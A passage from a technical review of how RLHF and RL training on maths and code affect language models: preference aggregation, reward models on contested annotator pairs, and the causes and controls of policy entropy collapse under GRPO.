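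Bradley–Terry also assumes that preferences are consistent across pairs. Suppose three equal groups rank tea, coffee and juice in the orders tea–coffee–juice, coffee–juice–tea and juice–tea–coffee. Tea then beats coffee, coffee beats juice, and juice beats tea, each by two to one. The best fit gives all three drinks the same reward, so the reward variance is zero even though every comparison had a clear majority.

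GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in each group, so it can discard the size of the gap even if the reward model has learned it correctly. With two possible responses, groups of 16, a reference model that gives each response equal probability, and $\lambda = 1$, the expected updates from reward and penalty balance when the policy suggests tea about 97% of the time, whether 51% or 90% of people prefer tea.

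### Preference collapse and preference matching

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, argue that standard training from human feedback distorts people's preferences even with a perfect reward model. They assume that training finds the exact optimum and that the share of people who favour a response is proportional to $e^{r(x,y)}$, which extends Bradley–Terry to many responses. They want the policy to give each response as often as people favour it, but only for questions without a single correct answer.

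The KL penalty prevents this match because the reference model's odds multiply the preference odds. If 60% of people prefer tea and $\lambda = 1$, the policy suggests tea 93% of the time when the reference model suggests it 90% of the time, but only 14% of the time when the reference model suggests it 10% of the time. A policy can match people's preferences on every pair only if $\lambda = 1$ and the reference model assigns every response the same probability, which no trained language model does.

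Xiao and colleagues use *preference collapse* for the extreme case, in which the reference model almost never gives one of the answers and, as a result, neither does the policy. Raheja and Pochhi use the same term for training without a KL penalty, where the policy always gives the highest-reward response. Xiao and colleagues also prove that result, but they mainly criticise the penalty that developers add to prevent it.

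Their remedy replaces the KL penalty with a bonus for the policy's own entropy over whole responses:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y) - \log \pi(y \mid x)\big]$$

This objective equals a constant minus the KL divergence between the policy and the distribution proportional to $e^{r(x,y)}$, so that distribution is the optimum. This requires the bonus's coefficient to be exactly 1. In the drinks example, the result is 60/40 whatever the reference model prefers. Xiao and colleagues also prove that no other bonus that depends only on a response's probability gives the same optimum, apart from variants with extra terms that don't change it.

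Applying the entropy bonus to every response failed on real text, because most possible strings of tokens are nonsense and the bonus rewards the policy for producing them. For OPT-1.3B, a small open model, perplexity (which is lower when a model predicts each successive token better) was about 7 with the KL penalty and 2,344 with the entropy bonus. Xiao and colleagues therefore applied the bonus only to responses whose probability under the reference model was above a threshold, and kept the KL penalty for the rest.

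They trained OPT-1.3B and Llama-2-7B with PPO on a public dataset of human comparisons. To measure the match, they sampled two responses per prompt and computed the KL divergence between the policy's relative probabilities for the pair and the reward model's. These are the settings behind their headline results:

| Measure | Llama, KL penalty | Llama, matching | OPT, KL penalty | OPT, matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
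| Divergence from reward model | 2.23 | 1.57 | 1.16 | 0.68 |
| Perplexity | 4.82 | 5.64 | 6.81 | 7.08 |
| Policy entropy | 1.05 | 0.79 | 1.85 | 1.71 |
| Average length in tokens | 108 | 254 | 110 | 229 |

The largest reductions in divergence were 30% for one model and 41% for the other. Across all six combinations of model and reward scale, with the best threshold for each, the reductions ranged from 13% to 41%. Even a divergence of 1.57 is far from a match, since a policy that always gave the less popular answer to a 60/40 question would have a divergence of only 0.92.

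Policy entropy fell, although the method is meant to encourage variety. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the threshold concentrates the policy on responses to which the reference model already assigns high probability. The longer responses raise another doubt about the metric. They note that a response's probability is a product over its tokens, so two responses of different lengths usually have very unequal probabilities. If the new method makes most responses similarly long, the divergence could fall for that reason alone.

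The metric also compares the probabilities of exact wordings. A policy could suggest tea and coffee equally often, each in thousands of phrasings, and any two sampled sentences could still have very different probabilities. Measuring collapse in the ordinary sense would require grouping responses by the opinion they express.

Later work has supported the concern but focused on the KL penalty as the cause. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) derives the same two-answer optimum and emphasises that typical penalty coefficients raise the population's preferences to the 10th or 100th power, as in the tea and coffee table. It also points out that one coefficient controls both how much the reference model counts and how sharply the policy favours the majority, so a developer can't adjust them separately. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the KL penalty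 as the common way to preserve a model's original diversity, but cites earlier work that blames the penalty for the loss of diversity. Both can be true, because staying close to the reference model preserves variety only if the reference model is itself varied.

A policy that matches the split in users' preferences represents opinion more faithfully across many conversations, but it can satisfy fewer individual users. Suppose 60% of users prefer tea and each user asks once. A policy that always suggests tea pleases 60% of them, while one that suggests tea 60% of the time and the alternative 40% of the time pleases an average of 52% (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). A policy can avoid this tradeoff if it can learn what each user wants or offer both options.

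### Reward models on contested pairs

In theory, then, a reward model trained on every annotator's label should give the two responses in a contested pair similar rewards. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025; first released in 2024) found that it didn't. The study used the individual labels behind two preference datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, which had previously been released with only pooled labels. On 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, annotators disagreed about which response was better and at least one had a strong preference.

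The researchers examined samples of these pairs by hand. They attributed most disagreement to the annotators' tastes or to unclear prompts. One pair could have several causes:

| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear task | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

They then trained reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct on either majority votes or all labels. With both methods, the gap between the two responses' rewards was similar for contested and agreed pairs. Training on all labels made the model less decisive on every kind of pair. On MultiPref pairs with broad agreement, its average probability for the response it favoured was 0.67, compared with 0.79 for the model trained on majority votes.

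The experiment tested whether a small gap could identify a contested pair. Detection is the chance that a model ranks a random contested pair as more contested than a random uncontested one, so guessing scores 0.5. The last model in the table predicts a mean and a variance for each response's reward.

| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref detection | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 detection |
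|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, majority votes | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Bradley–Terry, all labels | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Mean and variance, all labels | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |

Keeping all the labels therefore wasn't enough. The model with a variance detected contested pairs better without losing accuracy, though a score of 0.6 is still weak. A gap of zero alone can't show whether everyone finds two responses equally good or half the annotators strongly prefer each, but the variance can separate these cases.

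Language models acting as judges also often picked a winner when human annotators disagreed. On MultiPref, a judge picked a winner in 73.8% of contested pairs and 73.1% of agreed ones. On HelpSteer2, the rates were 57.3% and 64.6%, so the judge was slightly less decisive on contested pairs. When annotators disagreed over whether a model should comply with a request or refuse, the judge chose the compliant response 68% of the time. Policies trained on such a judge's scores would learn to favour compliance in these disputed cases.

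Later studies support the view that averaging ratings hides structure. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) analysed the same two datasets and found that ratings often form clusters or opposing camps instead of scattering slightly around an average. Its reward model predicts a whole distribution, which more often had several peaks where people disagreed strongly. *STABLEVAL* (2026) cites large-scale evidence from other annotation tasks that training on the proportion of annotators who chose each label gives better estimates of uncertainty than training on the majority vote. These studies do not establish that a policy trained on a reward that reflects this disagreement would give more varied answers.

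### When people accept more than one answer

Pairwise comparison can also make annotators appear to disagree when they don't, because they have to pick a winner even when both responses are fine. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) removed that requirement. Twenty Malaysian participants judged responses to 107 prompts about topics such as religion, language and work. For each prompt, three participants marked each of three responses as acceptable or not.

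On 85 prompts (79%), two or more responses each had support from at least two of the three participants. Selecting one winner would discard the other well-supported responses. For example, the answer to a question about the year of Malaysia's independence can be 1957, when Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia.

The 79% is about what chance would produce. Participants accepted 625 of the 963 responses they rated, or 65%. If they had accepted responses at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would have had two or more majority-supported responses. The figure therefore shows that people accept most of what they read, but not that they agree on *which* additional answers are valid. Chua and colleagues offer some evidence of such agreement in the written reasons, where participants defended discarded answers on coherent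 cultural or practical grounds.

The study also reports that choosing one winner made response A look dominant, with 57 wins to 36 for B and 14 for C, although B had the most acceptances overall. Some of A's lead may come from tie-breaking, because 44 prompts had no single top response. The study did not train a reward model. A reward fitted to acceptance rates would have scored many of the discarded responses close to the winner, so the study's criticism applies most directly to majority votes and other methods that keep only the top response.

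Pooling can also hide differences between groups. Chua and colleagues cite a 2024 survey in which 49% of young Malaysians supported continued privileges for Bumiputera (Malays and other indigenous groups) and 48% supported equal treatment. But 73% of Malay respondents supported the privileges, while 65% of East Malaysian respondents supported equal treatment. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to the national figures would learn a reward gap of 0.02 between the two positions, about what it would learn if almost everyone were indifferent.

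### Finer scales and better pooling

A scale with more than two points can record how strongly people feel. Two public policies might each have 60% approval, but nearly everyone could be close to neutral on one while people are at both extremes on the other. Developers often collect such detail and then discard it. According to Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, the annotators for Meta's Llama 3 chose among four strengths of preference, but training treated the top two as identical and dropped the rest.

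*Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation* (Kagrecha, Marklund and colleagues, 2025) tested how much information a better pooling method could recover from finer scales. The researchers asked 39 people in Thailand 1,020 questions about social attitudes, answered on an 11-point scale. They then predicted the distribution of answers from 19 of them using answers from some of the other 20. One method averaged the available answers and adjusted the result toward a typical distribution. The other was a neural network trained on the same kind of data. The researchers also converted the answers to two-point and five-point scales.

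On the two-point scale, the network hardly helped, needing about 17 people to match the result of averaging 18 people's scores. It needed 44% fewer people than averaging did on the five-point scale and 54% fewer on the 11-point scale. This is because averaging estimates each part of the distribution from whether a person's score falls above or below a threshold. It doesn't use the distance from the threshold, which can reveal, for instance, that someone rates everything harshly.

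With measures closer to those used for training reward models, the savings fell to 29% on the five-point scale and 36% on the 11-point scale. The network also needs its own training data. In a worked example with 10,000 questions, Kagrecha and colleagues estimate a net saving of 20% in the number of scores. They did not train a reward model or a policy, so the benefit to a language model is still a prediction.

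### When disagreement is error

*Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, distinguishes methods that treat disagreement as noise around a hidden true label from methods that model differences between annotators or predict the whole distribution of labels. Treating disagreement as noise is sometimes right. If three annotators check a sum and each independently makes a mistake 10% of the time, their majority vote is wrong only 2.8% of the time, and preserving the dissenting labels would preserve mistakes.

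Forced choices can produce noise even when annotators are careful. *SoliReward* (2025), which concerns reward models for generated video, argues that annotators must break ties arbitrarily when two candidates are about equally good. It cites a video-rating trial in which agreement between annotators was barely above chance. Pooling many such labels would bring the reward gap between the two candidates close to zero, which is correct when they are about equally good.

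Liu and colleagues defend averaging by citing the "wisdom of the crowd", as when 787 people at an English fair guessed the weight of an ox and their average was within a pound of the truth. Liu and colleagues assume that each annotator's label is an unbiased estimate of the share of the population that prefers a response. Under that assumption, coarse and fine labels lead to the same reward model given unlimited data, but finer labels reduce noise when data are limited. The argument supports averaging labels but not taking a majority vote, because the goal is to estimate how the population is split. It does not address what a policy should do with that split once the reward model has learned it.

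The sharpening caused by a small KL coefficient is useful when annotators disagree because some are mistaken, and harmful when they disagree because their tastes differ. If 60% of annotators choose the correct answer to a sum, a policy that gives that answer 98% of the time has removed most of their mistakes. If 60% prefer tea to coffee, the same policy chooses coffee only 2% of the time, although 40% of annotators prefer it. The reward gap is 0.405 in both cases, so it gives the policy no information about which kind of disagreement produced it.

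The causes Zhang and colleagues identified suggest that error accounts for a minority of disagreement on open-ended requests. But they inferred those causes from small samples, and the researchers who classified the pairs only moderately agreed. Asking the same annotators to judge the same pairs again would be a more direct test, because annotators with a settled preference should make the same choice twice, while those who made a random error usually would not.

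## Does policy entropy collapse during training, and what drives it?

Policy entropy usually falls steeply when developers train a language model on mathematics or code, unless they take steps to prevent it. Small changes to the training algorithm can slow or reverse the fall, so the reward is only one of several causes.

### How far entropy falls

*The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained eleven open models from four families with GRPO and two other algorithms, all without a KL penalty. In the first 200 steps, about a twelfth of training, entropy fell by 73% and the models made 76% of their eventual performance gain. Entropy then continued to fall toward zero.

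Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, give final values for one model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They trained it with GRPO on about 17,000 maths problems, with 16 rollouts per problem and no KL penalty. Before training, its average entropy on a sample of these problems was 0.366 nats, about the uncertainty of a choice between two tokens at 88% and 12%. The final value depended on how many times they updated the model on each batch of rollouts:

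| Updates per batch | Final entropy (nats) | Fall from the start |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.118 | 68% |
| 2 | 0.023 | 94% |
| 4 | 0.018 | 95% |

An entropy of 0.018 nats is roughly that of a choice between two options with probabilities of 99.7% and 0.3%. More updates per batch also lowered entropy on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and on both models responses became less varied in wording as entropy fell. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026) likewise describes collapse as common in GRPO training.

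Entropy rose in other settings. When Jin and colleagues loosened one clipping bound, it ended at 0.539, well above where it started. When they trained only on tokens with zero or negative advantage, it ended at 0.884.

### The covariance rule

A calculation from Cui and colleagues connects these changes to the advantages. At each position, the model gives every possible next token $v$ a score $z_v$, called a logit, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities:

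$$\pi_v = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

Differentiating the policy entropy $H$, measured in nats, with respect to one logit gives

$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial z_v} = -\pi_v\,(\log \pi_v + H)$$

The average of $\log \pi_v$ under the policy is $-H$, so the bracket is the token's log-probability minus the average. Raising the logit of a token with above-average log-probability lowers entropy, and raising that of a token below the average increases it. For small changes $\Delta z_v$ to all the logits, the effects add up to a covariance:

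$$\Delta H \approx -\sum_v \pi_v(\log \pi_v + H)\,\Delta z_v = -\text{Cov}_{v \sim \pi}(\log \pi_v, \Delta z_v)$$

The second half of the derivation replaces the logit changes with advantages. In the simplest version, known as the natural policy gradient, each logit changes by the step size $\eta$ times the token's advantage $A_v$, so

$$\Delta H \approx -\eta\,\text{Cov}_{v \sim \pi}(\log \pi_v, A_v)$$

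An ordinary gradient step on the logits also multiplies each change by the token's probability, which puts $\pi_v A_v$ in place of $A_v$.

Take three tokens with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and an entropy of 0.80 nats. Suppose one token earns a reward of 1 and the others earn 0, and subtract the average reward to get the advantages:

| Rewarded token | Advantages | Entropy change, natural gradient | Entropy change, ordinary gradient |
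|---|---|---|---|
| First (70%) | +0.3, −0.7, −0.7 | −0.31η | −0.10η |
| Third (10%) | −0.1, −0.1, +0.9 | +0.15η | +0.03η |

Rewarding a token reduces the policy's entropy if the token is already likely and increases it if the token is rare. With one rewarded token $k$, the covariance is $\pi_k(\log \pi_k + H)$, so the threshold is a probability of $e^{-H}$, which is 0.45 here. If training keeps rewarding the third token, entropy rises only until that token's probability reaches 37%, peaking at 0.99 nats, then falls toward zero as the policy concentrates on the token.

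Under this rule, halving every advantage halves the speed at which entropy changes but leaves the direction the same. Merging scores can therefore turn a rise in entropy into a fall only by changing which tokens receive higher advantages. When all rewards shrink by the same factor, GRPO's division by the standard deviation also removes the effect on speed.

By the same arithmetic, penalizing a likely token raises the policy's entropy, while penalizing a rare one lowers it. *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (2026) classifies updates by whether the token's probability is high or low and whether it rises or falls. *Cyclical Entropy Eruption* (2026), which studies agent training, derives the rule for whole responses. It also describes how an update can make all the sampled responses less likely, including the successful ones, if the failed responses closely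 resemble the successful ones and have larger gradients. The lost probability goes to responses that the policy did not sample.

### Two tests with different results

Cui and colleagues report that the covariance closely matched the measured changes in entropy and stayed mostly positive throughout training, which would explain the steady decline. Jin and colleagues recorded both versions of the covariance during five training runs but found only weak rank correlations with the change in entropy. They suspect the optimizer is responsible, because the derivation assumes plain gradient steps and they trained with AdamW, which rescales each parameter's update using its past gradients.

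In *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, Yu, Li and Wu (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters on 8,000 problems, using GRPO and five related methods. They then compared neighbouring checkpoints from the 11 runs that did not fail. The covariance correctly predicted whether entropy would rise or fall in 42 of 44 comparisons. Predicted and observed changes in entropy had a rank correlation of 0.986, and the median error was 12.7%.

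The two studies tested different halves of the derivation:

| | Jin and colleagues | Yu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability compared with | Advantages | Actual changes in the logits |
| Tokens | Those sampled in training | The whole vocabulary |
| Interval | Training steps | Between saved checkpoints |
| Result | Weak correlations | 42 of 44 directions correct |

The logits at a position determine its entropy, so Yu and colleagues confirmed only that a first-order approximation is accurate over the distance between two checkpoints. They did not test whether advantages change the logits as the rule assumes, which is the step that would connect a reward to a fall in entropy. Jin and colleagues found a weak relationship at that step.

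The optimizer may not be the only reason. The rule uses the advantage of every possible token at one position, but each rollout samples only one token there. A covariance computed from sampled tokens must therefore combine many positions. It can be positive because successful responses are more confident throughout, even if no position has a likely token with an unusually high advantage. Single steps are also noisy, so a relationship that holds on average over hundreds of steps can be weak from step to step.

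For these reasons, the rule reliably describes how logit changes alter entropy, but a developer can't yet use it to predict from the rewards alone how quickly entropy will fall.

### Narrowing from sampling noise

The policy samples likely tokens more often, so training reinforces them more often, but each reinforcement raises their logits by less. Sampling frequency is therefore an incomplete explanation for entropy collapse, though a common one. Suppose every response earns a reward of 1 and the algorithm subtracts no baseline. In the three-token example, the policy picks the first token 70% of the time, and each time that token's logit rises by 0.3η. The other 30% of the time, the logit falls by 0.7η. The average change is zero, as it is for the other two tokens.

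Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*, argue that the policy can narrow anyway, because the random pushes accumulate. If a policy chooses between two tokens with even odds, a random push might move it to 60/40 or 40/60. The average of these two outcomes is still even odds, but each has an entropy of 0.673 nats, down from 0.693. The next batch comes from the new policy, so nothing pulls it back to even odds.

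Their theorem covers repeated training on the policy's own samples when every sample gets the same reward. Expected entropy cannot rise if entropy is a concave (downward-curving) function of the parameters along every possible update. If the concavity is strict, expected entropy falls, and the guaranteed fall grows with the square of the step size and shrinks as the number of sampled responses increases.

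For a choice between two tokens with the log-odds as the only parameter, the concavity condition holds only while both probabilities are between about 18% and 82%. Outside that range, entropy is convex in the log-odds, so small random changes in the log-odds raise expected entropy. Language models give many of the tokens they generate a probability above 82%, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that entropy keeps falling throughout training.

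Experiments support the idea more broadly than the theorem does. Huang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on grade-school maths problems using plain gradient descent and a reward of 1 for every response, and entropy fell. It also fell when they gave every response a reward of −1, even though this penalises likely responses most often and might be expected to widen the policy. Entropy rose in many steps of that run, but rarer, larger drops outweighed the increases. These runs used a single random seed.

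They also compared ordinary reinforcement learning with and without advantage estimation. Entropy fell less with advantage estimation, although both versions reached a similar training reward. The baseline used in advantage estimation reduces noise without changing the expected update, so the comparison comes close to isolating the effect of noise. A small model, SmolLM2-360M-Instruct, gave the same result.

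In this account, higher gradient variance narrows the policy, so a merged reward that averages out judging errors could slow the fall in entropy. Huang and colleagues did not test merged rewards.

### Successes and failures

Jin and colleagues identify tokens with positive advantages as the main driver of entropy collapse. When the policy samples a token in a successful response, the update raises that token's logit and lowers those of the alternatives. A failed response has the opposite effect. In their experiments with four updates per batch, a model trained only on tokens with advantages of zero or more ended with an entropy of 0.015, close to the 0.018 of ordinary GRPO. A model trained only on tokens with advantages of zero or less ended at 0.884.

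The covariance rule doesn't explain this large difference. For a single prompt with a pass/fail reward, raising the chance of success is the same as lowering the chance of failure, so the average updates from successes alone and from failures alone point in the same direction. When the 70% token is rewarded in the example, both updates lower entropy, with successes contributing 30% of the average change in the logits under an ordinary gradient and failures contributing 70%.

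The cause must therefore be something that this average omits. It could be sampling noise, repeated updates or AdamW. GRPO also weights prompts differently, giving successes large advantages on hard prompts and failures large negative advantages on easy ones. Clipping could also be a cause, because frequent small pushes on likely tokens balance out only if rare successful tokens get large upward pushes, and clipping limits those large pushes.

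### Clipping, and rewards that carry no information

Clipping usually bounds the ratio of a token's current probability to its probability at rollout time at 1.2 for successful responses and 0.8 for failed ones. The upper bound mostly restrains unlikely tokens. A token that starts at 1% reaches the bound at 1.2%, but a token that starts at 90% never can, because it would need a probability of 108%.

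Random rewards isolate the effect of clipping on entropy. If a coin toss decides the reward, the advantages are unrelated to the tokens, so their covariance with log-probability is zero on average and the rule predicts constant entropy. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) derives this prediction but reports that, in random-reward experiments, entropy clearly depended on clipping.

Whether clipping raises or lowers entropy depends on the bound. Once a token's probability has risen past the upper bound, clipping removes updates that would raise it further but keeps those that would lower it, so on average the probability falls back. The tokens that get that far are mostly rare, so the upper bound lowers entropy. The lower bound raises entropy because it removes updates that would further reduce the probability of tokens that have already fallen past it, but keeps those that would increase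 it, which stops rare tokens from disappearing.

*Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested the two clipping bounds separately. Starting from saved checkpoints of Qwen2.5-3B, the researchers computed updates with both bounds, each one alone, and neither, then measured entropy on the same text. On average, adding the lower bound raised entropy and adding the upper bound lowered it, whether or not the other was present. Training runs with Llama models showed the same pattern. This comparison is more informative than a random-reward run alone, because accumulated sampling noise could also narrow the policy in such a run.

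The results from Jin and colleagues fit these directions. They used four updates per batch in every run:

| Permitted ratio | Final entropy |
|---|---|
| 0.8 to 1.2 (default) | 0.018 |
| 0.8 to 1.28 | 0.539 |
| 0.72 to 1.2 | 0.016 |
| 0.88 to 1.2 | 0.047 |
| No limits | 0.067 |

Removing both bounds raised entropy, so the upper bound had the stronger effect at the default settings. Entropy was highest with a looser upper bound and the lower bound still in place.

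Clipping can't be the whole explanation, because entropy still fell by 68% in a run with one update per batch. In that setup, the policy being updated is the same one that generated the rollouts, so every probability ratio is 1 and clipping has no effect.

### Reused rollouts and narrow data

Updating several times on the same batch makes entropy change faster in the direction it is already moving. Extra updates made entropy fall further under the default bounds and rise faster under the looser upper bound. Under the default bounds, going from one update to four raised the training reward but hardly improved accuracy on new maths problems, from 44.1% to 45.0%. The share of problems that the model solved at least once in 64 attempts fell from 74.4% to 71.3%.

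Training on fewer problems also lowered entropy. Jin and colleagues chose each smaller set either at random or from the largest clusters of similar problems, which should make it less diverse:

| Problems | Final entropy, random choice | Final entropy, similar problems |
|---|---|---|
| About 17,000 (all) | 0.118 | – |
| 10,001 | 0.118 | 0.114 |
| 5,031 | 0.100 | 0.107 |
| 2,538 | 0.104 | 0.087 |
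| 1,246 | 0.090 | 0.086 |
| 616 | 0.029 | 0.024 |

Training on similar problems gave lower entropy in four of the five comparisons, but the differences were small. Entropy fell sharply when the training set shrank from 1,246 to 616 problems, with both selection methods. The number of problems, and perhaps how often the model saw each one, affected entropy more than their similarity did. The model trained on 616 similar problems scored 45.1%, one point higher than the model trained on the full set, so accuracy did not fall with entropy here.

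### Ways to keep entropy up

Each of the main controls acts on one of these drivers.

Clip-Higher raises the upper clipping bound, often from 1.2 to 1.28, so that the probability of rare tokens in successful responses can increase further. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse* finds that this selectively preserves the updates that raise entropy. Clip-Higher doesn't set a target for entropy, so entropy can drift upward, and the method has no effect when the developer makes only one update per batch.

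*Penalties on high-covariance tokens* limit the updates that contribute most to the covariance. Cui and colleagues proposed Clip-Cov, which removes the gradient from a few of these tokens, and KL-Cov, which applies a KL penalty to them. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports that the original Clip-Cov setting affects only two in every 10,000 tokens.

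*Reweighting positive advantages* reduces the influence of successful responses. In one version, Jin and colleagues multiply the loss on the tokens in these responses by a factor between 0 and 1. They raise the factor by 0.05 when entropy is above a target of 0.2 and lower it by the same amount when entropy is below the target.

*Entropy bonuses* add a multiple of the policy's entropy to the training objective. They oppose narrowing whatever its cause, but the right strength is hard to find. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a coefficient of 0.001 reduced the collapse, while 0.002 made entropy keep rising late in training. Mistral AI's 2025 report on its reasoning model Magistral found that entropy fell on one dataset and exploded on another under the same bonus. A fixed bonus can't adjust to how strongly each dataset's rewards narrow the policy.

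The bonus also has less effect on a policy that has already narrowed. For a choice between two tokens, the slope of entropy with respect to the log-odds is 0.20 when the more likely token has a probability of 90%, but only 0.007 at 99.9%. An adaptive bonus addresses both problems because it acts only when entropy is below a target and grows stronger the longer entropy stays there.

Jin and colleagues compared these controls on Qwen2.5-Math-7B with four updates per batch. The table shows average accuracy on five maths benchmarks, the share of maths problems solved at least once in 64 attempts, and average accuracy across a coding benchmark and an instruction-following benchmark.

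| Training | Final entropy | Maths accuracy | Solved at least once | Coding and instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.366 | 20.4% | 68.4% | 13.2% |
| GRPO, no control | 0.018 | 45.0% | 71.3% | 21.1% |
| Higher upper bound | 0.539 | 44.0% | 73.8% | 18.6% |
| Clip-Cov | 0.209 | 45.0% | 75.8% | 19.5% |
| KL-Cov | 0.197 | 43.5% | 74.4% | 19.2% |
| Adaptive bonus, target 0.366 | 0.309 | 45.4% | 73.8% | 18.0% |
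| Reweighted successes, target 0.2 | 0.187 | 45.7% | 73.2% | 19.4% |

All five controls kept entropy at least ten times as high as it was with GRPO alone, but maths accuracy changed by only −1.5 to +0.7 points. The share of problems solved at least once rose by 1.9 to 4.6 points. These gains amount to only a few problems, since one extra problem solved on either of the two AIME exams adds 0.7 points to the average.

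The models trained with controls did worse on the coding benchmark than ordinary GRPO, scoring between 5.9% and 7.9% compared with 12.4%. Jin and colleagues trained only on maths problems, so this shows that higher entropy doesn't always help a model apply what it learned to a new kind of task.

Jin and colleagues also tested removing the gradient from randomly chosen tokens with positive advantages, in the same proportion as Clip-Cov. Final entropy was 0.058, much lower than the 0.209 with Clip-Cov, but maths accuracy was almost the same, at 44.9%. Choosing high-covariance tokens therefore kept entropy higher without making the model more accurate.

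Cui and colleagues report larger benefits. The *Recipe* page on their method, in the documentation for the training library verl, lists average gains over GRPO of 2.0% for a 7-billion-parameter model and 6.4% for a 32-billion-parameter one. The larger gain came from a model more than four times the size of the one Jin and colleagues tested, so the two sets of results don't directly conflict.

Yu and colleagues got mixed results from the same two methods. Clip-Cov had the best average accuracy on their 3B model, and KL-Cov on their 7B model. Late in training, the 7B model trained with Clip-Cov fell from 60.8% to 0.2% accuracy on a maths benchmark within 400 steps. Its responses grew until they hit the length limit, and it almost stopped giving final answers in the required format. By then nearly all rollouts were failing, so most groups had no reward variance and Clip-Cov had few updates to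 act on.

*What Broke & Why* recommends Clip-Cov but describes a similar limitation. One run with Clip-Cov did well at first, but then its responses became too short. A run without it maintained its entropy, but its accuracy fluctuated. Both cases suggest developers should read entropy alongside accuracy and response length.

### Does a higher reward cost entropy?

Cui and colleagues found that, in runs without any entropy control, performance $R$ followed entropy closely enough to fit a simple formula:

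$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b$$

The coefficients $a$ and $b$ are fitted to each case. If $a = 0.2$ and $b = 0.8$, performance is 0.44 at an entropy of 0.6 nats, 0.58 at 0.1 nats and 0.60 at zero. The formula caps performance at $b - a$, so a policy that has used up most of its entropy has little left to gain. Cui and colleagues conclude that policies trade entropy for performance and that running out of entropy limits further progress.

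The formula has some theoretical support. *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models* (2025) derives it as an approximation, but only if the ideal policy earns the full reward on every prompt and the learning rate shrinks exponentially on a particular schedule. *Flexible Entropy Control* cites a separate result that, without entropy control, policy entropy limits the gradient's size. A policy that has narrowed would therefore also learn more slowly.

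The formula doesn't show which change causes the other, because rising accuracy can lower entropy by itself. For a pass/fail reward, Huang and colleagues split the entropy of whole responses into three parts. If a share $\rho$ of responses succeed, then

$$H = h(\rho) + \rho H^{+} + (1-\rho)H^{-}$$

where $H^{+}$ is the entropy among successful responses, $H^{-}$ is the entropy among failed ones, and $h(\rho)$ is the uncertainty about success itself, at most 0.69 nats. In their experiments, failed responses usually had several times the entropy of successful ones. Suppose the values are 150 and 50 nats. If accuracy rises from 20% to 60%, total entropy falls from about 130 to 91 nats, although successful responses are as varied as before.

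Yu and colleagues found a similar gap at the level of single tokens. In all 12 trained models, failed responses had higher average entropy than successful responses to the same questions, and the difference was statistically clear in ten. This way of losing entropy makes the relationship between accuracy and entropy nearly linear. Over the range that Jin and colleagues observed, from 0.37 nats down to almost zero, $e^H$ is also nearly linear in $H$, so a good fit isn't evidence for one explanation over the other.

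Runs that control entropy are a better test of whether a policy has to lose entropy to improve. Jin and colleagues used the adaptive bonus to keep entropy near its starting level for much of the training, and accuracy on AIME 2024 still rose, to 34.0%, compared with 31.4% for ordinary GRPO. The formula therefore describes training without entropy control, and not every policy has to follow it. But the bonus gained only 0.4 points on average over the five maths benchmarks, so preserving entropy did not raise the limit on accuracy by much.

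Entropy also does not reliably indicate which model is better. Across the runs on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the rank correlation between entropy and accuracy was −0.89 on the coding benchmark and +0.63 on the instruction-following benchmark. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the instruction-following correlation was −0.83. In the experiments by Yu and colleagues, the most accurate 3B model had one of the lowest final entropies. Another method drove entropy almost to zero within the first quarter of training, but accuracy on MATH500, a standard maths benchmark, rose from 49% before training to 61% for its 3B model and from 36% to 71% for its 7B model.

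## What nuance do trained models lose, and is the merged signal to blame?

A policy can ignore one criterion almost completely without much change in its average score, as happened with the tool-calling model that never learned the required format. This is a loss of nuance in the first sense, because the policy does not respond to each criterion separately. Other studies examine whether a trained policy still gives varied answers, whether it recognises that people disagree, and whether its reasoning still depends on the prompt.

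### Answers become more alike

Tomihari (2026), in *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*, trained Pythia-2.8B for six epochs with GRPO, using ArmoRM as the reward. The entropy of the response's first token, measured on 500 prompts after each epoch, fell every time. Only the prompt precedes the first token, so differences in previously generated text don't affect this comparison. But the measure is narrow, because a policy could begin every answer with the same word and still vary the rest.

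Tomihari therefore also sampled several responses, converted them into numerical representations of their meaning and style, and measured how far apart they were in each. Both distances shrank during training. They also shrank with RLOO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so that step in GRPO can't be the only cause.

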